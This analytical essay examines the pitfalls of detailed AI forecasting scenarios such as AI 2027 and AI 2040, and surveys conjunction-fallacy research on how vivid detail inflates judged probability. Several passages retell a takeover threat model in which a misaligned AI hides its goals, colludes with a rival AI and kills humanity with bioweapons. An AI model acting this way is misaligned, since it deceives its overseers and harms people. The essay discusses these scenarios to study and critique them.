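# Pitfalls of Writing Detailed Scenarios About Advanced AI

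## What AI scenarios are and what their authors warn about

An AI scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of how events could lead from the present to some future state of artificial intelligence. It usually includes dates and choices made by companies, governments, and sometimes the AI systems themselves. Most scenarios lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans at roughly any intellectual task, or go on to superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every such task.

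The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024. In one of the story's two endings, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read the story, including US Vice President Vance.

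In October 2025 the same group published a short essay, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which urges people to write more scenarios but acknowledges four drawbacks. Readers can fixate on specifics, the format is dense, writing a scenario can create false confidence, and writers can anchor too much on one story. These drawbacks matter more when a scenario is more influential, and one that a vice president has read probably has some influence.

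### Forecasting, planning and scrutiny

People write scenarios for different reasons, and a complaint that is fair against one kind can miss another entirely.

A scenario forecast is a single scenario that its authors offer as their best guess. *AI 2027* is one. Its authors say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they are not recommending anything. They chose 2027 because it was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

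In scenario planning, an organisation writes several different scenarios, usually without probabilities, and tests its decisions against all of them. *The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is an example about AI. The think tank began with 25 factors that could shape AI's course and cut them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations, and the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it excluded an all-out US–China AI race in a world where AI never automates AI research. It grouped the remaining combinations into rough families and ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings. In one scenario, progress stalls, leading either to a mild slump with plenty of useful products or to a wave of automated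 hacking after someone strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. The think tank calls the set "not predictive". Policymakers are meant to use it to ask how a proposal would fare in each scenario.

In scenario scrutiny, someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which it works, and looks for the point where the story stops being plausible. The AI Futures Project describes doing this to its own plan for a US–China pause in AI development. The pause needed verification technology that did not yet exist, so the writers added a crash programme to build it. A proposal that passes may still be bad. The group compares the exercise to asking a construction firm for blueprints, which a client can reasonably demand from every bidder but which aren't enough to justify awarding the contract.

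### How to write a scenario forecast

The procedure behind *AI 2027* goes back to 2021. That June, in *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) outlined an event where participants would write future histories and then attack the implausible parts of each other's, asking, for instance, whether the US government would really do nothing at that point. The host was AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI, which had run two such workshops by October. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the method, in which writers draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, and keep revising it until the criticism subsides.

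Kokotajlo's own contribution grew into a long blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which has the clearest explanation of how to produce the draft. The writer starts in the present and writes the most plausible history they can of the next year. They then treat that year as having happened, write the following one, and continue to whatever ending results. The direction matters to Kokotajlo because most authors know their ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach a chosen ending.

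Each year in the post builds on the one before. In its version of 2023, the largest AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and use up a significant fraction of the leading chipmaker's output, so further growth looks hard. As a result, nobody trains anything substantially bigger in 2024, and companies spend their money refining the models they have. This in turn makes it fashionable in 2025 to run models for longer before they answer. An early mistake will therefore tend to carry through the later years. Kokotajlo admitted that at numerous points he kept a development he found implausible because he could think of nothing better and needed to move on.

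The *AI 2027* team used the same procedure but put in far more work. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which each participant plays a government, company or other actor and follows its incentives. More than 100 people gave feedback. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, that when the writers reached the really strange parts of 2027, they would stop to play several games and take ideas from what happened. He estimated that *AI 2027* took about five people working full time for more than half a year, compared with perhaps two months of half-time work for the 2021 post.

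The team worked out some details more carefully than others. They built quantitative models for computing power and the pace of AI progress, but for the 2028 presidential election they asked around, found that nobody knew who would win, and had Vance win. Kokotajlo told Sun that readers shouldn't read much into that choice.

### The plots of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. China steals the company's Agent-2 in February 2027. In March its successor, Agent-3, can match the best human programmers, much faster and more cheaply. By September Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its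 makers did not intend. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story has two endings from this point. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the American and Chinese AIs strike a secret bargain. In mid-2030 the resulting system kills humanity with biological weapons. The authors wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards, as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Going by Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, this ending is also troubling, because if developers do manage to align the AI, power by default falls to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and US executive-branch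 officials.

The authors' confidence varies across the scenario. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the story depends on AI accelerating its own development, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than described.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, takes a similar form, but the group presents it as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it starts in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, except that the American government makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and will thwart America when that serves them. The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They track down an estimated 98.5% of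 existing AI chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI capability in step. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems on a par with the top human experts and set those systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

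Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors put the chance of the plan or something like it happening at 5–20%, so they agree with critics who say governments will probably never behave this way. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the plan is meant to set a minimum standard for rival AI policies. Anyone who proposes one should be able to say where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good.

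### The four costs

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* appeared between these two scenarios, when the group was already working on the later one. Most of the essay describes the faults that scenarios can expose in policies, and the drawbacks of scenarios come near the end.

*Getting hung up on specifics* happens because a story follows one path. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so readers cannot see which parts the authors are sure of. They also cannot see which details would substantially change the main conclusion if removed, and the debate may turn to trivia. The AI Futures Project recommends supplements, expandable boxes and plenty of footnotes, all of which it used in *AI 2027*.

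Scenarios have low *information density*. A policymaker can take in a few abstract principles at a glance but needs much longer to read a scenario. The group thinks the time may be well spent, since a story is more engaging and easier to understand, but it advises authors to provide a clear list of the main ideas for people in a hurry.

*Illusory confidence* occurs when a writer becomes surer of a view because it is now more concrete, while remaining confused about the parts of the story they glossed over. The AI Futures Project thinks some of this is probably unavoidable, but responds that abstract argument leaves people even more confused, and that outside reviewers and readers can find the remaining confusion.

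The essay calls *anchoring too much on a particular scenario* perhaps the biggest risk. The future is hard to predict, so even a best guess may be unlikely, and a policy that suits only that guess may fail if events go differently. A footnote adds a psychological reason, the simulation heuristic. People judge an event more likely the more easily they can imagine it, and a writer can imagine the future they described far more easily than the alternatives. The group's remedy is to choose policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, and to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

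This warning comes from advocates of the method. The AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny underrated and ends its essay by challenging readers to try it on their own proposals. People who have put years into a method have little reason to invent faults in it, so the admission is decent evidence that the faults are real. It is much weaker evidence of how large they are, and the essay doesn't measure any of the four. The essay also gives no support for its claim that scenarios reduce confusion more than abstract arguments do, though the case for accepting the faults partly depends on that claim.

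The group had already adopted or planned most of the remedies, and at least one depends on other people. Kokotajlo told Sun that a fuller tree of scenarios would dispel the illusion of certainty, but the group's contest for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor in his view. He also told Sun his impression, as an interested party, that some readers took *AI 2027* to be more confident than it was, though most seemed not to.

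### Why these futures are hard to test

The future of advanced AI is mostly hard to test, because people can check the outcome only after they have made the decisions that depend on it, or never. By contrast, people can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather the next day, so they don't need to argue about whether the forecasting method breeds false confidence.

Advanced AI is hard to predict partly because it has no precedent. *AI 2027* compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go, but says superhuman AI would depart even further from past cases. It compares predicting the last months of 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions in this field, and gives this as a reason to plan for several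 futures at once.

Timing makes this worse, because the committee in *AI 2027* has to vote before anyone can establish whether Agent-4 is misaligned. Kokotajlo argues in Rodriguez and Cox that a capable misaligned system might well hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. Governments would also have to adopt a recommendation such as Plan A before anyone could see its results, and even then nobody could see what would have happened without it.

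Some of a scenario's claims, such as those about chip controls, company revenues or what AI assistants can do, can be checked within a year or two. The AI Futures Project counts it as a merit of concrete predictions that people can later see who was right. It is less clear how much success on those claims should raise trust in the later, stranger ones. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the record of his 2021 post should shift people's views somewhat, but that *AI 2027* spans more technological transitions and is in that respect harder to get right.

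Where outcomes do arrive, forecasters have a standard way of keeping score. It starts from a probability judgement, which is a number attached to a definite event, such as a 70% chance that a given law passes by December. Calibration is the match between such numbers and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over forecasts:

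$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 70% for each of the ten is perfectly calibrated on this set and scores $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$. An overconfident forecaster who said 95% each time scores $(7 \times 0.05^2 + 3 \times 0.95^2)/10 \approx 0.27$, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. The score also depends on how well a forecaster can tell the events apart. One who said 90% for the seven that happened and 10% for the three that did not would score 0.01.

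A story like *AI 2027* does not directly fit this scheme. It gives no probabilities for most of its events, so a grader must first pick out the claims and decide what probability, if any, the authors would have given each. Kokotajlo told Collier that scenarios complement ordinary probability forecasting rather than replace it. The central event also happens at most once. If one person gives an AI takeover by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, the outcome will give one of them a better Brier score but provide almost no evidence about which of them is well calibrated.

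## What writing out a scenario can reveal

Despite the four drawbacks, defenders of detailed scenarios think that detail catches mistakes that abstract argument misses. It is harder to skip the difficult parts of a plan when you have to write what happens in March and how the Chinese government responds in April than when you state the plan as a principle. The AI Futures Project tells writers to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, by which it means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing.

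### Six weaknesses in AI plans

The group's essay lists six weaknesses that these questions can expose, and illustrates most of them with short examples that it admits are oversimplified.

The simplest problem that writing out a scenario can reveal is the "applause light", a proposal that consists mainly of values nobody objects to. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may have a worked-out proposal, or may have little in mind beyond approval of democracy. They will find out which when they try to write down who builds the system and who can switch it off.

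Other plans have a definite goal but leave its consequences unexamined. Many AI strategies rely on beating China to AGI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps a year. It could try to wreck the Chinese programme by hacking, license the technology to Beijing, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Someone who says only "win the race" hasn't chosen among these options, which would lead to very different worlds.

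Writing out a scenario can expose a bad analogy that might survive for a long time in the abstract. For example, past automation moved workers into new jobs, but AGI could also do the jobs people would retrain for. A writer who has governments respond to AGI with retraining programmes must say which jobs the displaced office workers take. They might move to manual work, or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to consider whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long automated researchers would take to solve robotics and automate the manual work too.

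Optimistic scenarios often assume, without giving a reason, that an important actor will ignore its own incentives. A government that signs an AI treaty still has its old reasons to race, so it will probably look for a way out. Following incentives can also reveal moves that the writer had missed. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that, while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he noticed that once one company pulls ahead, rivals a few months behind gain an interest in calling for regulation.

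A reader of the essay objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The group partly anticipates this in a footnote, where it accepts that actors may fail to serve their own interests but asks the writer to explain why. That seems a fair answer, though a writer who follows it will have to explain a great deal.

Writing out a scenario can also show that a plan misses the main problem. The group's example is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The group imagines the point in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain, with its Chinese rival close behind, must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it is hard to see how it would help at that point.

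A supporter of liability could reply that they worry mainly about people misusing AI, and that courts would still exist to award damages in those cases. They could also reply that liability is only one useful measure among several. The group accepts both replies. For a modest measure, it suggests imagining a future in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how much one had to change one's default story to reach that future.

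How effective liability appears therefore depends heavily on the scenario. Liability does little in *AI 2027*, which should worry people who expect a similar future but few others.

### The missing verification technology

The remaining weakness is inconsistency, and the group has an example from its own work, a pause that needed a crash programme. While drafting what became *AI 2040*, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, which gave the agreement a deadline. But neither government trusts the other, and each would be tempted to train a more powerful system in secret. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, in August 2026 that they might well cheat unless each could catch the other.

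The draft therefore relied on something that nobody in the story had built, so the writers added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. The name comes from the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

Under the finished plan, companies may keep running existing AI systems for customers in private, but they must train new ones in the open. Inspectors therefore need technology that can assure them that a data centre meant for running existing systems isn't secretly training new ones. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make a data centre extremely inefficient for training. Research and training would take place at separate sites, where monitors from several countries would log the activity and publish it.

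The discovery changed the plot, and the group says it also changed their current policy priorities. This is probably the essay's best evidence that writing out a scenario is useful. Someone arguing from principles could easily agree that a pause needs verification and never notice that the verification work has to start years before the pause. Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, and said he had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it.

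People may not have needed a story to find the verification problem. Verification is an obvious issue in any arms-control agreement, and researchers have studied it for AI agreements in technical reports that contain no story. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends a verification consortium, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre in an ordinary list of policy proposals.

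Putting a crash programme into a story also doesn't show that the programme would succeed. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own technology assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the scenario, governments go from immature prototypes to a near-total accounting of the world's AI computing power in about three years. The project identified a real gap in its plan, then assumed that engineers and inspectors could work fast enough to close it.

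The scenario still had at least one other gap after a year of work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he might regret that nothing very important happens in it until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would realistically come first and would make the deal easier to reach.

### Questions nobody had asked

Kokotajlo also values scenarios for raising questions he would not otherwise have thought to ask. His usual example comes from *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote before ChatGPT existed. When he reached the point in the story where large numbers of people talk to chatbots, he had to decide what happened next. He realised that people would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, and that companies would have to train them to give some answer. He guessed that the first answers would be dull official denials and that customers would push for something more interesting.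 He told Collier that he thought of the question only because he had written that far into the story. He considers his guess about where the process would end partly right and partly wrong.

A stranger example comes from the war games for *AI 2027*, where some players proposed having very capable AIs design a lie detector that worked. The American and Chinese governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much more credible. The president also used the device to test officials for loyalty. Many failed, and the game went on to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. Because this discovery came from people playing a game together, it is at best indirect evidence of what writing a story can reveal.

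*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, suggests that detail might help because people who forecast one narrow quantity can forget that others will react to it. The post's author expected Covid lockdowns to make a bigger difference between countries than they did, having failed to foresee that people would stay at home anyway once they heard about crowded hospitals. Someone who tries to describe a city with overflowing hospitals and busy restaurants will probably notice that something is wrong, but may miss it when working only with infection rates and doubling times. The author offers this as a guess and concedes that the sense of having missed something foreseeable may be hindsight bias.

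The replies to the post make the guess seem less likely. The author had also written that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had highlighted in advance that companies would connect increasingly general AI to the internet for profit, making the old debate about keeping AI in a sealed box largely irrelevant. One commenter pointed out that publications from 2015 and 2018 had already discussed the financial incentives to do this, so abstract reasoning about incentives had apparently been enough to anticipate it. Another commenter said that people who speculate about disasters often underestimate how much others will react to danger, and had criticised a particular AI vignette on those grounds. So a writer can produce a detailed story and still have nobody in it react to the coming catastrophe.

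### Arguing about a particular step

Kokotajlo told Collier that people who disagree about AI often talk past each other because they use abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff". If each side offered a story, they could see where the stories diverged.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) shows how this can work even when only one side has written a story. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but mostly leaves timing aside. He objects to the race ending's assumption that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet even this ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if technology is advancing that quickly, people should be able to use some of it to protect themselves.

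Buterin then goes through the killing step by step. The AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected could cut it another threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he reckons is enough to stop even measles from spreading. Routine genetic sequencing of the environment would also make it hard for a new virus to reach the whole world unnoticed. Buterin claims that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI already in a powerful position, though he doesn't think humans would come out of such an attack well.

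Buterin also disputes that the AI could instead hack the defences or persuade people not to build them. He expects developers with access to good bug-finding AI to fix flaws before they release their software, and he wants people to have their own AI advisers to help them resist manipulation. He grants that many of these measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in the world of 2025, but replies that *AI 2027* isn't set in that world.

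This disagreement affects policy. If nobody can defend against the leading AI, survival depends on whether that AI is aligned, and a well-meaning company has some reason to race ahead. If defence can keep up, a single dominant AI is itself a danger, and Buterin concludes that spreading AI capabilities more widely helps keep a balance of power.

Buterin relies on the world's second-strongest AI to install the sensors and filters, but by this point in the race ending the American and Chinese AIs have struck their secret bargain. His defence therefore needs another strong AI that stayed out of the bargain and still works for humans. He lists a similar precondition, that the leading AI's puppets don't run physical security everywhere, and thinks it could go either way. The dispute has therefore narrowed from whether AI could kill everyone to who would control the next-best systems in 2030. That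 question is still hard, but people can look for evidence and policies that bear on it.

### One path or a cloud of possibilities

Some people doubt that a single story is a sensible way to express beliefs about the future. In January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* came out, two people on an online forum were arguing about whether humans would keep power after AGI. One asked the other for a detailed scenario, but he was reluctant to give one. He said he saw the future as a cloud of possibilities that gets harder to describe further ahead, and that a scenario running far into the future would falsely suggest he was confident in one specific account.

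The first participant replied that a writer needn't expect events to follow a clear, predictable path. People often think better when they have a specific story to discuss, and writing one sometimes shows the writer that they missed an important consideration or assumed something implausible. Whenever he tried to imagine power passing quickly from humans to AIs without a violent takeover, the story didn't seem to make sense, so he wanted to see how the other man would tell it. He also conceded that scenarios probably wouldn't settle their technical disagreements, such as how likely AI is to improve explosively through better software alone. A third participant, a keen scenario writer, said he too saw many uncertain possibilities and didn't think they disagreed about this.

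The defenders seem right about what a scenario can reveal to its writer. Any range of possible futures is made up of specific ones, so someone who thinks a peaceful transition is likely should be able to describe at least one way it could happen, even if they give that exact version almost no chance. Kokotajlo sees his own work this way, and told Sun that *AI 2027* is extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written.

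But the sceptic also worried about the impression a scenario leaves, and the reply mostly doesn't address this. A private draft can expose a bad assumption without misleading anyone, but readers of a published scenario see one path in vivid detail and have to take the other possible paths on trust.

### What a plausible scenario proves

The AI Futures Project treats it as a big red flag if nobody can write a plausible scenario in which a plan solves the hard problems. Such a failure is real evidence against the plan when its supporters have spent months trying, but it shows very little when an opponent gives up after an afternoon. Even a capable writer may fail to think of the path that events would actually take.

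Successfully writing out a plan proves less, because it shows only that the plan is conceivable. *AI 2040* was evidently written with this in mind. Friedman reports that its authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening (slightly below the range that Rodriguez and Cox report), and that their own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

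Friedman argues that *AI 2040* also makes the test too easy by assuming the political change its plan depends on. To make the deal attractive to China, the scenario gives it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. These are the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse, but the American government in the story accepts them because it makes only good choices. Part of this is unavoidable, since anyone who recommends a policy has to imagine the government adopting it. *AI 2040* can therefore help test what would happen if America adopted Plan A, including whether China might plausibly agree, but it is a poor test of whether America would adopt it.

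The case for detail also rests on examples, and scenario writers supplied most of them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* wrote that gaming out the plan had brought a huge number of crucial considerations to light, but this commenter had spent many months working on it. A fairer test would give the same policy problem to two groups of analysts. One group would write scenarios, and the other would spend the same number of hours on ordinary memos and criticism. Independent judges would then count the serious flaws each group found. The advocates offer no such comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from writing a story and how much from a capable team thinking about one plan for a year.

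## Specific details: what they do to a story's probability and to the debate about it

However much a writer learns by adding details to a story, each one makes the story less likely to come true as written. The reason is the conjunction rule: two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

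For a longer story, the chain formula gives the exact probability:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \times P(C \text{ given } A \text{ and } B)$$

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. "P(B given A)" is the chance of B in a world where A has happened, which can be much higher or lower than the chance of B as seen from today.

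A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added, even when each step seems likely. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance once the previous steps have happened, the whole story has about a 35% chance. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, discussed the tradeoff between detail and plausibility in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He explained that the team had seen no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. The greater worry is that a detail that lowers a story's probability can make the story feel more probable to readers.

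### Linda, Poland and a plausible motive

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

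Tversky and Kahneman think that people answer by judging how well each description resembles Linda, and mentioning feminism improves the resemblance. When they removed the sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule. With the sketch, the error was hard to eliminate. When students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.

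Linda's sketch has no plot, but some of the other problems are more like scenarios because the added detail supplies a cause. In one, students read about Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey of adult men. Fifty-eight percent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the researchers broke the causal link by giving the age to an unrelated man.

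Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, although the motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when it explains the act reasonably well, is fairly likely, and doesn't come to mind until someone mentions it. A scenario writer who keeps asking what each actor wants will produce many such motives.

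In the most relevant test, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and this suspension would also happen. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the forecasters rated the more detailed event more than three times as likely. They also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own and a 0.36% chance when it came with a dramatic rise in prices.

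Different people judged the two versions, so no single forecaster contradicted themselves. The result also doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The invasion may have made a break seem too likely, or the group without it may have set their estimate too low because they hadn't thought of a way a break could happen. A defender of scenarios could prefer the second explanation, since the story would then have corrected an oversight. But even if forecasters learned from the story that a break was more likely than they had thought, they should still have given the invasion plus the break a lower probability than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people partly confuse the chance of both events with the chance of a break given an invasion, which is much higher.

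Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but consider them highly misleading as a main tool for estimating probabilities. The design of their Istanbul test also resembles how people usually encounter scenarios. Readers of *AI 2027* see the detailed version without the bare outcome for comparison.

### Did people misread the question?

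Some psychologists deny that these answers are mistakes. They think people are sensibly answering a slightly different question from the one the experimenter meant. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the term. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the others included "possibility" and "conceivability". The students had some reason to read the question this way, because an experimenter who describes Linda at length presumably wants people to use the description, which would be irrelevant to a question about logic.

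The same researchers then asked students to imagine 200 women who fitted Linda's description, and to estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 students in one study broke the rule, and three of the 23 in another did. When students had ranked the statements by probability, 82% to 88% broke it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer credit much of the improvement to the word "frequency", which has fewer meanings than "probability". When they mentioned the 200 women but still asked for probabilities, 67% of students broke the rule.

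Tversky and Kahneman noticed a similar improvement in 1983 but explained it differently. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. If so, frequencies should help much less when each person sees only one of the two descriptions, and Kahneman and Tversky later found that the error returned in that case. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was responsible for the error, since "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is one or the other, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" does.

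The two sides tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of several descriptions. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out the either-or reading. He predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. The table gives the average estimates from this study and from a replication 20 years later.

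| What else the questionnaire listed | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other occupation | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Nothing | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five other descriptions, which students ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Nothing (replication) | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman was right when students could compare Linda's job with something else; otherwise, Hertwig was right. Kahneman admitted that Hertwig's success completely surprised him, and guessed that people think more analytically about a description on its own. Hertwig replied that experimenters could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to list. They still disagreed when the project ended.

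The replication supports Kahneman on the narrow question of wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people online the version with nothing else listed. Both phrases produced estimates about twice as high as the one for bank tellers. But the researchers also described James, a bohemian college dropout, and asked how many people like him were Republicans and how many were Republican artists. That sketch produced no error, so the effect depends on the story as well as the question.

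Detailed scenarios can mislead readers whichever side of this dispute is right. The misreading defence fits the Istanbul forecasters poorly, since they answered on a numerical scale and many of them dealt with forecasts professionally. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "a credible story", a well-made scenario will seem probable to readers whatever its odds, and they may make decisions as if the odds were good.

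### Multiplying a scenario away

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about rapid AI progress. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he writes that *AI 2027* reminds him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He thinks the scenario persuades more through narrative technique than through forecasting. This is a reasonable warning to readers, but it isn't evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors overestimated the probability of their own story, which Kokotajlo has called extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written.

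Marcus then makes the opposite mistake. He supposes that the scenario depends on eight developments, gives each a 5% chance (which he considers ridiculously generous), and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. Multiplying them gives

$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of AI replacing humanity with tame, human-like creatures within a decade is indistinguishable from zero.

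Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate or low probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. As one forum commenter objected, multiplying is valid because the chain formula is true. People make mistakes in the numbers they put into the formula and in how they interpret the product.

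People often use the probability of each stage as it looks today, but the formula requires its probability given the earlier stages. Marcus's list includes reliable AI agents and new ways for AI systems to process information. A company that had already built reliable agents could use them to work on the other developments. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is about one in 2,600, which is ten million times Marcus's figure. If each of the seven has an 80% chance instead, the product is about 1%. These numbers have no better basis than his, but they show how much of his result comes from assuming independence.

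Small underestimates also compound. Many people are reluctant to call a stage 95% likely, even when the earlier stages would make it almost inevitable. If each of eight stages has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 66% chance. Someone who cautiously puts each stage at 80% will get 17%.

Finally, a stage in the story may be unnecessary for the outcome. Marcus calculates the chance that the whole scenario unfolds as described, but draws a conclusion about the outcome, which could happen in other ways. He also gives two accounts of what happens if a stage fails. In one passage, a late development delays the timeline, and in another, a single missing step makes the entire scenario collapse. Someone deciding whether to prepare for advanced AI would react very differently to a delay than to a collapse.

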